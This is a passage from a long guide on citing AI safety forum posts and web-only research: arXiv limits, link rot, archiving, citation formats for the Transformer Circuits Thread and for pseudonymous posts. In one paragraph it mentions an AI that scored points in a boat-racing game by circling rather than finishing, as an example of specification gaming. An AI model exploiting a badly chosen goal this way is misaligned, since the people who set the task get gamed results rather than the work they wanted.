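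An empirical post is easier to put on arXiv, because the review rule does not apply and a single paper fits within the cap. It must still be written up like a conference paper, with methods, results and a reference list, and a new author needs an endorsement. Hendrycks advised against listing technical deep learning work only under artificial intelligence, since the categories for machine learning, language or computer vision are likely to suit it better. Holmes recommended using as few categories as possible, because the moderators of each one will look at the paper. Listing the paper in only one of the more specific categories would follow both pieces of advice.

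Small results are harder to get onto arXiv. Gault reports that arXiv has complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of "salami papers", in which researchers split one study into several articles. A forum post with one experiment and one graph could easily look like either. Its author might do better to wait and submit several related results together.

An author with ten posts would need at least five months to submit them all, and each rejection would use up one of the month's places. If Nanda had made his two failed attempts in the same month, he could not have submitted anything else until the next. Slow moderation could add to the delay, because an author whose two October papers were still under review in November could submit only one more before reaching the limit of three active submissions.

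Combining posts into one paper uses fewer of an author's allowed submissions, and arXiv sometimes asks authors to merge similar submissions, but Byrnes's case shows that a merged series may not look like a paper either. telescoper was unsure whether the cap covered replacements of existing papers, but arXiv's policy applies it only to new submissions and limits replacements to one a week only after the fifth version. An author can therefore correct the arXiv copy when the forum post changes. Removing the paper is harder, because arXiv treats every announced paper as part of the permanent record and considers removal only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

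The cap also undermines an idea that was popular in the comments on Brauner's post. Simeon Campos wanted to pay someone to contact authors, convert their posts and publish them, all in one place. A single account can now submit only 24 papers a year, and arXiv tells endorsers to endorse only people submitting their own work. A service could still prepare the files if the authors submitted them themselves.

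Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on principle, arguing that it limits the science entering the record to what volunteers have time to moderate, even though AI tools let researchers go from a question to a result in days. Forum authors already work at roughly that pace, so the cap gives them another reason to leave small results on the web.

### Other places to deposit a post

Byrnes wrote that OSF "seems fine". A deposit there gives readers a stable document to cite and doesn't require the conference formatting that arXiv's moderators seem to expect. But it won't reach the people who scan arXiv's new papers, and it lacks the prestige of an arXiv listing.

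OSF also hosts SocArXiv, a social science preprint server with its own moderators and rules. In November 2025 it paused submissions on AI topics, and for about three months it turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorised about AI's future. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant partly to encourage these authors to distribute their work elsewhere. SocArXiv now has a policy on AI, but most alignment research would still be a poor fit for a social science server.

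A philosophical post might suit PhilPapers, which one commenter recommended for its milder moderation. Universities run repositories too. When arXiv restricted review and position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository invited the university's computer scientists to deposit theirs there and get a DOI immediately. That helps people at Stanford, but many forum authors have no university affiliation.

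## What happens to a citation when the page moves, changes or disappears?

Most forum posts have no copy on arXiv or in a repository, so a citation to one depends on its web address. The address may stop working (link rot), or the page may change after someone cites it (content drift). Link rot is easier to notice because the reader gets an error message. After content drift, the reader may assume that the citing author read the same text.

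### How often web references fail

*Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined over a million references to ordinary web pages, such as blogs and project sites, drawn from more than 3.5 million science, technology and medicine articles published from 1997 to 2012. It checked whether each address still worked and whether a web archive had a copy from around the time of publication. It estimated that "reference rot", its term for link rot and content drift together, affected one in five of all the articles and seven in ten of the articles that cited any web pages.

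These numbers mostly reflect missing archive copies, not broken links. Klein and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration*, explain that an article counted as affected if even one of its web references was dead or had no archived copy from within 14 days of the article's publication. About three quarters of the references had no such copy, so a working, unchanged page could count as a failure. Link rot alone was less common, affecting 13% of arXiv articles from 2012 and 18% of those from 2005. For articles published by Elsevier, the figures were 22% and 41%.

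*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) measured content drift in the same references. For each one, the researchers looked for the last archived copy before the citing article's publication and the first one after it. They kept the reference only if the two copies matched perfectly on four measures of text similarity, to be confident of what its author had seen. About 314,000 of the 1.06 million references passed. In August 2015 the researchers could compare 241,091 of these with the live page, and the text had changed in 76% of them.

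Many of those changes may not have mattered, because the researchers counted even a small difference in wording. One new comment on a LessWrong page would have counted as a change. By a looser standard, about 70% of the pages cited in arXiv articles from 2012 were still much the same three years later. Many references were also to homepages, which are expected to change. The homepage of R, a statistics program, accounted for 6,697 of the million references. But the method excluded pages that had changed around the time of publication, and those probably kept changing more than the rest.

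More recent links seem to last better. Cao, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Open Science*, extracted the links from 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2011 to 2021 and trained a classifier to pick out those leading to data or to methods, such as code. They requested each address in late August 2022 and counted anything other than the standard success code as a failure. About 15% of the links from 2011 failed, compared with less than 5% of those from 2021.

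The study's overall totals are hard to reconcile with these rates. About 17% of data links and 13% of methods links failed across the whole period, which seems too high if the yearly rates ran from under 5% to about 15%. The researchers may have counted each address once in the totals but every mention of it in the yearly rates. Popular links tend to survive, so counting them repeatedly would lower the yearly rates. The researchers did not look at the pages themselves, so some working links may have led to the wrong content, and some failed links may have led to pages that block automated requests but open normally in a browser.

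Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, tried to download the code for papers at five leading machine learning conferences. For NeurIPS papers from 2025, 2,067 of the 5,066 links they had identified as code links (41%) failed, compared with 27% for papers from 2021. Link rot cannot explain why newer links did worse. The researchers used a language model to find the code link in each paper, and they acknowledge that it sometimes picked a link to another tool instead. The number of NeurIPS papers with no web address fell from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, which suggests that the conference's standard forms had begun to add links to every paper, giving the model more chances to pick the wrong one.

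*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) is a smaller study, but its results are easier to interpret. The researchers looked for the code and data behind 104 papers on using AI to confirm security flaws in software, and could access them for 59. Two links worked at the first check but had expired by the time the researchers tried to download the files. Both led to a service that provides temporary anonymous links for peer review.

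None of these studies measures how often citations to safety posts fail. The two largest include no articles published after 2012, six years before the Alignment Forum opened. Cao and colleagues' yearly rates are for data and code, but a reference to a forum post would usually belong to their third category, which includes background citations. The two studies from 2026 covered only research materials.

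All such studies also depend on finding the links. In *Toward Robust URL Extraction for Open Science*, Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues (2025) found 87 web addresses by hand in ten arXiv papers, but a search of the extracted text recovered only 22. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) showed that many links are stored behind clickable words, where a search of the visible text cannot find them.

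A direct study would collect the posts that papers cite, test every link, and compare each page with an archived copy from the time of the citation. Safety posts might do better than the averages above. Most are single articles on well-maintained sites, and Cao and colleagues found that links to popular sites were more likely to survive.

### One post with six addresses

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* is available on lesswrong.com, alignmentforum.org and greaterwrong.com, an independent site that displays LessWrong's content in a different design. On all three, the address works with or without the title at the end, so the same text has at least six addresses.

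| Part of the address | In this example | Does it vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Site | lesswrong.com, alignmentforum.org or greaterwrong.com | Yes |
| Folder | posts | Sometimes, for instance when a reader opens a post as part of a series |
| Identifier | HBxe6wdjxK239zajf | No |
| Title | what-failure-looks-like | Yes, and the address works without it |

The forum's software finds the post by the identifier in its address and ignores the words that follow, so old links would still work if Christiano changed the title. The title is still worth including in the citation, because a reader could search for it if the address stopped working.

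Software that compares whole addresses could count this essay as six works and divide its citations among them. Cao and colleagues did some routine tidying before counting, removing "http", "https" and "www" from the start of each address, but that would still leave all six. Following redirects often helps. Mannocci, Baglioni and Manghi (2022), in *Knock knock! Who's there?*, tested the addresses of research repositories and found that the 10,954 that responded, some with error pages, led to only 9,353 distinct addresses. But the three forum sites each display the essay instead of redirecting readers to a common address, so an index would have to recognise the shared identifier or match the references by title and author.

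A link to a comment can be mistaken for a link to the post, because the comment's address is usually the post's address with a code added at the end. If a reader comments on one of Christiano's posts, a program that discards the code would credit the comment to Christiano.

### When a site moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an early essay on why it is hard to specify what one wants, has had three main addresses. It appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2007 and later moved to LessWrong, which opened in 2009. LessWrong addresses then contained a folder called "lw", a short code ("ld" for this essay) and the title. When LessWrong changed its software in 2018, every post got a longer identifier like the one in the table. The new software stores the old codes and redirects old links to the right post.

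The Alignment Forum imported the posts of its predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, and matched their old numbers to its new identifiers. Old links go through the old forum's domain, agentfoundations.org, so they work only as long as somebody renews that domain and keeps it pointing at the new site. Because of the move, two correct references to the same post may name different forums.

AI companies have reorganised their sites more often. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an AI that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going in circles instead of finishing the race. Researchers still cite it as an example of an AI exploiting a badly chosen goal. The post began on a separate blog site, then moved to OpenAI's main site, where its folder changed from "blog" to "research" and then to "index". DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (2020), which collects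 similar examples, changed domain after the company became Google DeepMind in 2023. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) moved from an "index" folder to a "news" folder.

All three companies have generally forwarded old links to posts as well known as these. It is less clear whether they have done the same for obscure posts. Automated checks might not settle the question, because OpenAI's site often blocks automated visitors, so a program may report a working page as dead.

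A redirect can also hide a broken link. Mannocci and colleagues found sixteen repository addresses in Norway that forwarded to a page explaining that the link was invalid. They also found addresses that forwarded to pages unrelated to the original repository. A program that checks only whether a page loads might count these as working links.

### Edits and deletions

Forum authors can edit a post without saying what changed, which can make an earlier critic look wrong. LessWrong saves numbered revisions of posts, and adding a revision number to the address opens that version. Company blogs rarely offer anything similar, so the original opening of OpenAI's *Hello World* survives only in a reader's complaint.

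Comments also change a page, and Klein and colleagues mention blogs that attract comments as an example of content drift. On a forum, this can affect how readers judge the research. A post may look unchallenged when somebody cites it but have a convincing objection underneath a month later, so the citing author did not necessarily overlook the objection.

Authors can also withdraw a post by turning it back into a draft, and other people who open the link then get an error message. GreaterWrong does not protect against this, because it takes its text from LessWrong.

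Moderators sometimes delete posts too. In 2010 Yudkowsky removed a post in which the LessWrong user Roko suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but not helped to create it. The idea became famous as "Roko's basilisk", and people who wanted to discuss the original had to rely on copies elsewhere. A copy on a personal site preserves the argument, but readers have to trust the site's owner not to have changed it.

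### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | If the page moves or disappears | If the text changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Fixes a move, but not a deletion | No help | Site owner |
| Version history | No help | Shows earlier versions | Site owner |
| Access date | Helps a reader choose an archived copy | Shows which version to look for | Citing author |
| Copy in a web archive | Keeps the text available | Preserves the text as captured | Anyone |
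| DOI for a deposited copy | Keeps the copy available | Identifies a fixed version | Usually the post's author |

Site owners are in the best position to prevent link rot, and Google Scholar advises them to redirect old addresses, but a citing author cannot make them do it. An access date is easy to add, but it is useful only if a version history or an archive has a copy from about that time.

**Archived copies.** The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, is the largest public web archive. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* checked it for copies of 5.4 million addresses that the Pew Research Center had sampled. About 26% of the addresses no longer worked. The archive had copies of most of these, but 10% of the sample had neither a live page nor a copy. Another 18% of the sample still worked but had no copy, so their text could be lost if the pages disappeared.

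An author who cites a post can save a copy the same day in case the page later moves, changes or disappears. The Wayback Machine does this for free through "Save Page Now". Perma.cc, which Harvard's law library developed for courts and scholars, also saves copies and gives each one a permanent link. Some authors then cite the copy instead of the live page. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) does this for blog posts, tweets and company pages, because people had later revised or withdrawn some of the claims it reviews.

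Klein and Van de Sompel object that linking only to an archived copy makes the reference depend on the archive, which might also move or close, and makes the current version of the page harder to find. They recommend giving the original address, the copy's address and the date. If the archive fails, a reader can use the original address and the date to look for a copy in another one. Their method takes a minute or two and requires nobody's permission, so it is probably the best choice for someone citing another person's post.

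Authors who want other people to cite a post can deposit a PDF of it in Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and get a DOI for it. Zenodo gives each version its own DOI, as well as one that covers all versions, so anyone citing the post can specify the exact version. The deposit does not include later comments on the forum post or edits to it. Depositing someone else's post normally requires that person's permission.

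A DOI still depends on the repository to keep the link working, as Jones and colleagues point out. Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, found that more than a fifth of European repositories were dead, counting those that had moved to a new address without properly forwarding the old links. About 12,000 scholarly works referred to material at the dead addresses. Zenodo should be safer than most because CERN runs it, but an author choosing a small university repository should find out who will maintain it.

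Archives work best for pages that are mostly text, and less well for those with interactive figures. Michels and colleagues explain that the Wayback Machine saves a page's code but does not run its scripts, so copies of posts on X show only a notice that JavaScript is unavailable. For these posts they cite copies on archive.today, which saves the page as it appears on screen. The Internet Archive also lists JavaScript-heavy pages and sites that block bots among the obstacles to web archiving.

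Incomplete archiving is mostly not a problem for forum posts, but it is a serious one for papers with interactive figures, like the one by Gurnee and colleagues. If a figure loads its data only when a reader clicks on it, an archived copy made without that click will not include the data. The copy may then have the paper's full text but lack the evidence for one of its claims. A screenshot shows only one state of the figure, so anyone who cites a particular result should save that view and describe the settings that produced it. Researchers who publish interactive figures can help more by depositing the data and code in a repository, so that others can rebuild the figures if the original page stops working.

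## How is the web-only Transformer Circuits Thread cited?

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* is probably the best place to see how researchers cite work that exists mainly as web pages. Its papers have interactive figures and no DOIs, and several of the best known have never appeared in a journal, at a conference or on arXiv. Researchers cite them in at least half a dozen formats.

### From Distill to the Thread

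The site takes its name and much of its style from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that launched in 2017. *Distill* published peer-reviewed articles as web pages with interactive diagrams and registered a DOI for each. From March 2020 to April 2021 it ran a "thread" called Circuits, a series of linked articles by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI about what the parts of an image-recognition network compute. *Distill*'s editors announced a hiatus in July 2021. Olah had co-founded Anthropic by then, and in December his team there started its own thread about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Anthropic still lists the *Distill* series at the bottom of the new site's front page.

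The Thread looks like *Distill*, but it publishes one team's work and has no independent editors. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) cites a work from each. The *Distill* reference gives a volume, an issue and a DOI, so readers could still find the article if the site moved. The Thread reference has no such protection, because it gives a web address and the date it was last visited, 6 October 2026.

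Anthropic's feed for the site lists 54 items up to July 2026, not counting the *Distill* series. Nineteen are *Circuits Updates*, the team's collections of informal lab notes. The rest include very long papers, essays, videos and software. Three of them are on other sites (two on Anthropic's alignment blog and one on GitHub), so a program that recognised Thread publications by their web address would miss them. The month an update is named for may also differ from the month it was published. The August 2024 update came out on 6 September, and the September one on 1 October.

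The front page tags the earliest items as papers, notes or infrastructure, but nothing after March 2022 has a tag. For later items, readers have to rely on one-line descriptions such as "a preliminary note", which don't appear in a reference list.

Readers also cannot safely ignore the site's informal notes, because they contain part of the method of one of its flagship papers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper summarises how they trained the autoencoders and refers readers to the April 2024 *Circuits Updates* for the details.

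In October 2024, Anthropic published what it called a preliminary note introducing crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared by several layers of a model. A year later, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a crosscoder with ten million features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. They rightly cite the note as the source of the technique, but the reference doesn't show that it was preliminary.

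### Checks before release

Anthropic's team gets outside comments on at least some of its papers. Gurnee and colleagues thank seven people for reviewing an early version of the counting paper. At least five of them had written work cited in it, and two had co-authored a study that Gurnee and colleagues call perhaps the most relevant to their own. These reviewers knew the subject well and had an obvious reason to object if the paper misdescribed earlier research. Most conference papers have fewer than seven reviewers.

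Readers can't see what the seven wrote, though, or whether the authors took their advice. By contrast, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) ends with comments from invited outside researchers, some of whom had reproduced parts of the results. The global workspace paper of July 2026 also came with published commentaries. The notes get a lighter check, usually from a named colleague who edits them.

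### Which papers are on arXiv?

Some Transformer Circuits Thread papers have had arXiv copies for years, and Anthropic has recently added more, so the site's reputation as web-only is partly out of date.

The oldest major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), sets out a way to reverse-engineer small language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) examines a mechanism that helps models continue a pattern they have already seen, and *Toy Models of Superposition* explains how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a sparse autoencoder to separate such concepts in a one-layer model.

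*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), published in March 2025, introduced a method for mapping the steps by which a model arrives at an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), published the same day, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes.

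| Paper | On the Thread | On arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | December 2021 | No known copy |
| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | March 2022 | September 2022 |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | September 2022 |
| Bricken and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | No known copy |
| Templeton and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity* | May 2024 | May 2026 |
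| *Circuit Tracing* | March 2025 | No known copy |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | March 2025 | No known copy |
| Gurnee and colleagues, on counting | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Lindsey, on introspection | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues, on emotion concepts | April 2026 | April 2026 |

Importance doesn't explain which papers have arXiv copies, since *A Mathematical Framework* and *Circuit Tracing* have none and are as well known as any on the list. arXiv's rules don't seem to explain it either. These are long empirical or technical papers with reference lists, and even under the new cap, one person could submit the missing four in two months. Anthropic seems to be starting to post copies regularly, since the three newest papers in the table all reached arXiv within about three months and one older paper is now there too.

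An arXiv copy of a Thread paper also differs slightly from the web version. The web version of *Towards Monosemanticity* has links at the top to browsers for exploring the features, which a PDF would lose. In the arXiv copy of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, readers must click on a feature's number and go to the web to see a larger sample of the text that activates it. Both that copy and Lindsey's have a link to the HTML version just below the authors' names.

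### Two versions and one citation

Gurnee and colleagues describe the arXiv copy of their counting paper as "an archival version" and recommend the original "for its improved interactivity and styling". In an appendix, they ask academics to cite the paper with a BibTeX entry that classes it as an article, lists the *Transformer Circuits Thread* as the journal, and gives the year as 2025 and the address of the web page. The entry doesn't mention arXiv. In a LaTeX document that uses the entry, the site's name appears where a journal's name normally goes, so the reference looks like one to a journal article with the volume and page numbers missing.

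Some people will follow this request, and others will copy the citation that arXiv offers. The effect on the paper's citation count depends on the index. Suppose forty papers cite the web version and ten cite the arXiv copy. Google Scholar could report all fifty, because it is designed to group versions of the same work and the title and authors are identical here. arXiv gives its papers DOIs, but the Thread doesn't, so a system that counts only references matched by DOI would report at most ten and leave out every citation that follows the request.

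The year can cause confusion too. The introspection paper is Lindsey (2025) when cited from the Thread, but may be Lindsey (2026) when cited from the copy. A reader who sees both could take them for two papers, particularly since Lindsey has written several on related subjects.

Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a web article from Stanford, cites the same emotion paper twice. The first entry in its reference list is the arXiv copy, with authors, title and DOI. The second is just the address of the Thread version. Software could easily match the first entry to the paper, but it would need a record of what was at the address to match the second.

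The suggested citation can also contain mistakes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists 26 authors on its first page, but the BibTeX entry at the end has only 22, omitting Alex Tamkin, Esin Durmus, Tristan Hume and Francesco Mosconi. Few readers would notice, because most reference lists shorten so many names to "et al.", but an index that built its record of the paper from a full reference could leave those four without credit.

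A paper with no arXiv copy can still have more than one web address. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) is on the Thread, but it also has a page on the company's main website with the paper's full title, an abstract and a button that leads to the Thread. That page is dated 5 October 2023, a day after the paper. Citing the company page by mistake sends readers to a summary instead of the paper.

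The simplest way to cite a paper with two versions is to put both in one reference, with the Thread's address followed by the arXiv DOI. The Thread's address is included because the authors asked for it and the interactive evidence is there. The combined reference takes an extra line but works for both people and software.

### How authors write the reference

Without a settled format to copy, authors have made up their own. Five papers from 2026 cite *A Mathematical Framework* in four ways. Two of them, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, name the Thread as though it were a journal and give the year and URL, much as Anthropic suggests for its newer papers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* adds the access date. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the year and URL but doesn't name the Thread.

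The fourth way is to cite the paper as if it were an ordinary journal article. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives no address for the paper but places it in volume 1, issue 1, page 12 of the Thread, which has no volumes, issues or page numbers. An index probably generated these details, and authors then copied them from one another. Someone sorting a survey's sources by publication type could easily count the paper as a journal article.

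References to other Thread papers vary in the same way. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) cites *Circuit Tracing* as an article in the Thread but gives no URL. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) does the same for a May 2026 Thread paper in which Claude learns to translate its internal activity into plain language. Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a month and a URL for both of the March 2025 papers but names no publication. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the site's domain name as the publication for *Towards Monosemanticity*.

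When a Thread paper is also on arXiv, authors can cite either copy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites *Toy Models of Superposition* by its Thread address, while *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the arXiv copy.

Anthropic's own researchers cite the Thread inconsistently. The counting paper's reference list names the publication as "Transformer Circuits" for *Circuit Tracing* and "Transformer Circuits Thread" for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and it gives a URL but no publication for the crosscoder note. All three are from the same site, and the first two came out on the same day.

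A reader can quickly find any of these works by searching for its title, but the varied citations make it harder to count how often researchers cite the Thread as a whole. A search of reference lists for "Transformer Circuits Thread" would miss Birardi and Paulo's entries for the March 2025 papers. Searching for just "transformer circuits" would bring in papers that use the words as an ordinary technical term, including *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which has them in its subtitle. Searching for the web address would miss references that omit it and could miss some that include it. In text extracted from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, one address has lost the hyphen in the site's name, probably because the line broke there, so a link checker would try the wrong domain.

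Some writers credit the company instead of its researchers. The abstract of *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) attributes the emotion findings to "a recent paper from Anthropic", and the first author, Sofroniew, appears only in the main text. This is reasonable in an abstract, where space is short and more readers will know the company than the first author. It works less well in a reference list. *CLT-Forge* (2026) gives "Anthropic" as the author of one entry, although it lists the individual researchers for *Circuit Tracing*.

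**Citing a single note.** When a page contains several notes, a good way to cite one is to link directly to its section. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for part of the May 2023 *Circuits Updates*. The counting paper does the same for another note in that update, a toy model by Olah and Josh Batson, and credits them as its authors. If Anthropic relabels the section, the link will still open the right page but won't jump to the note.

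### Does an arXiv copy bring more citations?

Comparing the citation counts of Thread papers with and without arXiv copies would be the obvious test, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison with dated figures from a named index. Undated figures would be of little use because counts for popular papers rise every week. The reference lists described above can't replace this comparison because they all come from works that cite the Thread. They show how people cite it, but not how many relevant papers leave it out.

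*Scaling Monosemanticity* offers the best chance of a fair test of whether posting a copy increases citations. It existed only on the web for two years before Anthropic posted the copy in May 2026. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier paper by many of the same people about the same technique, still has no known copy. If the first paper's citation rate rose relative to the second's after May 2026, the copy would be a plausible reason. Google Scholar is slow to update existing records, so it would be best to wait until well into 2027 to compare them. Even then, a jump might mean only that Google Scholar had started counting references it used to miss. The researcher would have to check the citing papers' publication dates to tell new citations from old ones.

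Comparing *A Mathematical Framework* with *Toy Models of Superposition* would be easier but less informative. *A Mathematical Framework* is nine months older and covers a different subject, so a difference in their citation counts could have many causes besides availability on arXiv.

Even without citation counts, it's clear that a paper can attract citations without an arXiv copy. At least five papers from 2026 cite *A Mathematical Framework*, more than four years after it came out. *Agentic Large Language Models* also recommends the whole site to readers who want the foundational research in interpretability.

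### Would this work for anyone else?

An unknown researcher shouldn't expect the same result from a personal website, because Anthropic has advantages unrelated to where it publishes. Olah and several colleagues already had readers from *Distill*, and the company announces major papers on its main site. Outside researchers also can't examine Claude's internals, so they have to cite Anthropic's work to discuss them. Templeton and colleagues do not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and they leave the units off some graphs, partly for competitive reasons. An independent author who withheld that much would probably have trouble getting the results taken seriously.

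Less famous web-only work also gets cited, including by Anthropic. The counting paper cites two forum posts by Adam Yedidia on how GPT-2 tracks word positions, a blog post by Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau on a similar question, and a page from Liv Gorton's personal site. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites a LessWrong post about a single component of a small transformer. These are narrow technical results, apparently cited more for their content than for where they appeared.

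Interpretability researchers may be unusually willing to cite web-only work. Many of them publish on the web themselves and read one another's posts, and they have been citing interactive articles since *Distill*. The intended readers of a forum post on AI policy may search only academic databases, and are less likely to cite it.

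## What do style guides and journals require when a post is cited?

The main academic styles all let authors cite a forum post under a pseudonym. Journals differ more on where the reference can go, and a reference outside the main reference list usually doesn't add to the post's citation count.

*interpreting GPT*, which the writer nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in August 2020, is a good test case. Its subtitle, "the logit lens", became the name of one of the simplest tools in interpretability. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the numbers into a score for each possible token. nostalgebraist applied the same calculation after earlier layers and found that the results often looked like rough early predictions. When the text ended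 in "an aut", an early layer gave "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to "oregressive".

nostalgebraist did not turn the post into a paper, so researchers who use the technique have to cite the post itself. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) presents an improved method and credits the original in its text as "(nostalgebraist, 2020)".

### One post in five formats

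In these references, "URL" stands for the post's full address.

| Style | Reference |
|---|---|
| APA, 7th edition | nostalgebraist. (2020, August 31). *Interpreting GPT: The logit lens* [Online forum post]. LessWrong. URL |
| Chicago, 18th edition | nostalgebraist [pseud.]. "Interpreting GPT: The Logit Lens." LessWrong, August 31, 2020. URL. |
| MLA, 9th edition | nostalgebraist. "Interpreting GPT: The Logit Lens." *LessWrong*, 31 Aug. 2020, URL. Accessed 5 Dec. 2026. |

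Authors who write in LaTeX usually store their references as BibTeX entries:

```
@misc{nostalgebraist2020,
  author       = {{nostalgebraist}},
  title        = {interpreting {GPT}: the logit lens},
  howpublished = {LessWrong, \url{URL}},
  month        = aug,
  year         = {2020},
  note         = {Accessed 5 December 2026}
}
```

biblatex, a newer system, has an entry type for web pages:

```
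@online{nostalgebraist2020,
  author       = {{nostalgebraist}},
  title        = {interpreting {GPT}: the logit lens},
  organization = {LessWrong},
  date         = {2020-08-31},
  url          = {URL},
  urldate      = {2026-12-05}
}
```

The BibTeX entry puts the address under "howpublished" because BibTeX's oldest styles ignore a separate URL field. In both systems, the braces around "GPT" keep it capitalized in the many styles that convert titles to lower case. The double braces around the author's name stop the software from treating an organization such as "Google DeepMind" as a person with the surname DeepMind, though they make no difference to a one-word name.

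**The author's name.** Purdue OWL's *Web Sources*, a guide to Chicago style, tells writers to use a screen name when the author's real name is unavailable. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Citation, Documentation of Sources* recommends adding "[pseud.]" after a pseudonym, in answer to a question about a blogger called Bionic Mosquito. Without the label, a reader might take the pseudonym "nostalgebraist" for a typing error or the name of a website.

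In APA style, the author's screen name follows the real name in square brackets if the real name is known, according to Federation University's *Forum comment*. Otherwise, the reference gives only the screen name. John Wentworth's posts would therefore appear under "Wentworth, J. [johnswentworth]", which helps readers match the reference to the username on the page.

Marianopolis College gives similar advice for MLA style, telling students to supply the real name "if possible". That shouldn't be an invitation to investigate, since someone who writes under a pseudonym may have good reasons for it. Douglas College's *MLA (9th ed.) Citation Style* explains that MLA style also accepts pseudonyms, especially when the author is well known by one.

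In a chapter on interpretability methods, Bau Lab calls a post signed with a pseudonym "an anonymous blog post". The chapter links to the post, but readers have to click to learn whom to credit. MLA style doesn't use "Anonymous" even for works with no named author, and starts the citation with the title instead.

The post *interpreting GPT*, by nostalgebraist, is on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and GreaterWrong displays it too. The podcast The Nonlinear Library correctly introduces its audio version as a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and Bau Lab is also correct in naming LessWrong as the site.

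The Modern Language Association's *MLA Handbook* (2021) has the most precise rule. Writers should name the website that published the version they consulted, but not one that led them to it. Someone who found the post through a Google search would name LessWrong, not Google. The rule is harder to apply to GreaterWrong, which shows the whole text but takes it from LessWrong. A writer who applies the rule strictly might name both sites. Naming only LessWrong is simpler, and its page also includes comments from people who aren't members of the Alignment Forum.

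In APA style, the format of a LessWrong citation depends on whether the site counts as a blog or a forum. Western University's *How do I cite a blog post?* explains that APA treats blogs as periodicals, so the blog's name goes in italics like a journal's. The University of Lethbridge's *APA Citation Style, Seventh Edition* shows a separate template for forum posts. The forum template fits LessWrong better because many people post there and discuss one another's work, but a reader could find the post from either version.

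A reference to a post includes the posting date. LessWrong displays dates in the reader's time zone, so a post dated 31 August may show 30 August to some American readers. Most machine learning papers give only the year in their references, which avoids the problem.

The post has also changed since then, and one of the changes affects its argument. nostalgebraist originally reported that GPT-2 seemed to discard its input almost immediately, because the numbers after the first layer looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the distance from the input instead. By that measure, the jump at the first layer was much smaller, and the early layers preserved some words, such as "plasma", strikingly well. nostalgebraist added these results and thanked both commenters, but the note about the addition is undated. A second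 note, dated 17 May 2021, announces new code.

Anyone who disputes a claim in a post should specify which version of the post they read. Chicago style allows a citation to include both a publication date and a modification date. In biblatex, the "version" field can hold LessWrong's revision number.

MLA style calls for an access date if a work has no publication date or if, like a forum post, it is likely to change or disappear. APA asks for one when a page is likely to change and has no archived history, according to Lone Star College. LessWrong keeps old revisions, so the APA reference above omits the access date, though including it does no harm.

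### Harder cases

**A comment.** In the discussion below the post, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, suggested training a simple model to reconstruct the input from each layer's numbers. Someone who used that idea should cite the comment, because a reference to the post would credit nostalgebraist with it. Royal Roads University gives the APA format, which uses the commenter's name as it appears on the page and up to the first twenty words of the comment as a title:

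> evhub. (year, month day). This is very neat [Comment on the online forum post "Interpreting GPT: The logit lens"]. LessWrong. URL of the comment

Chicago style normally puts a comment only in a note, with the commenter's name, the date and a reference to the post.

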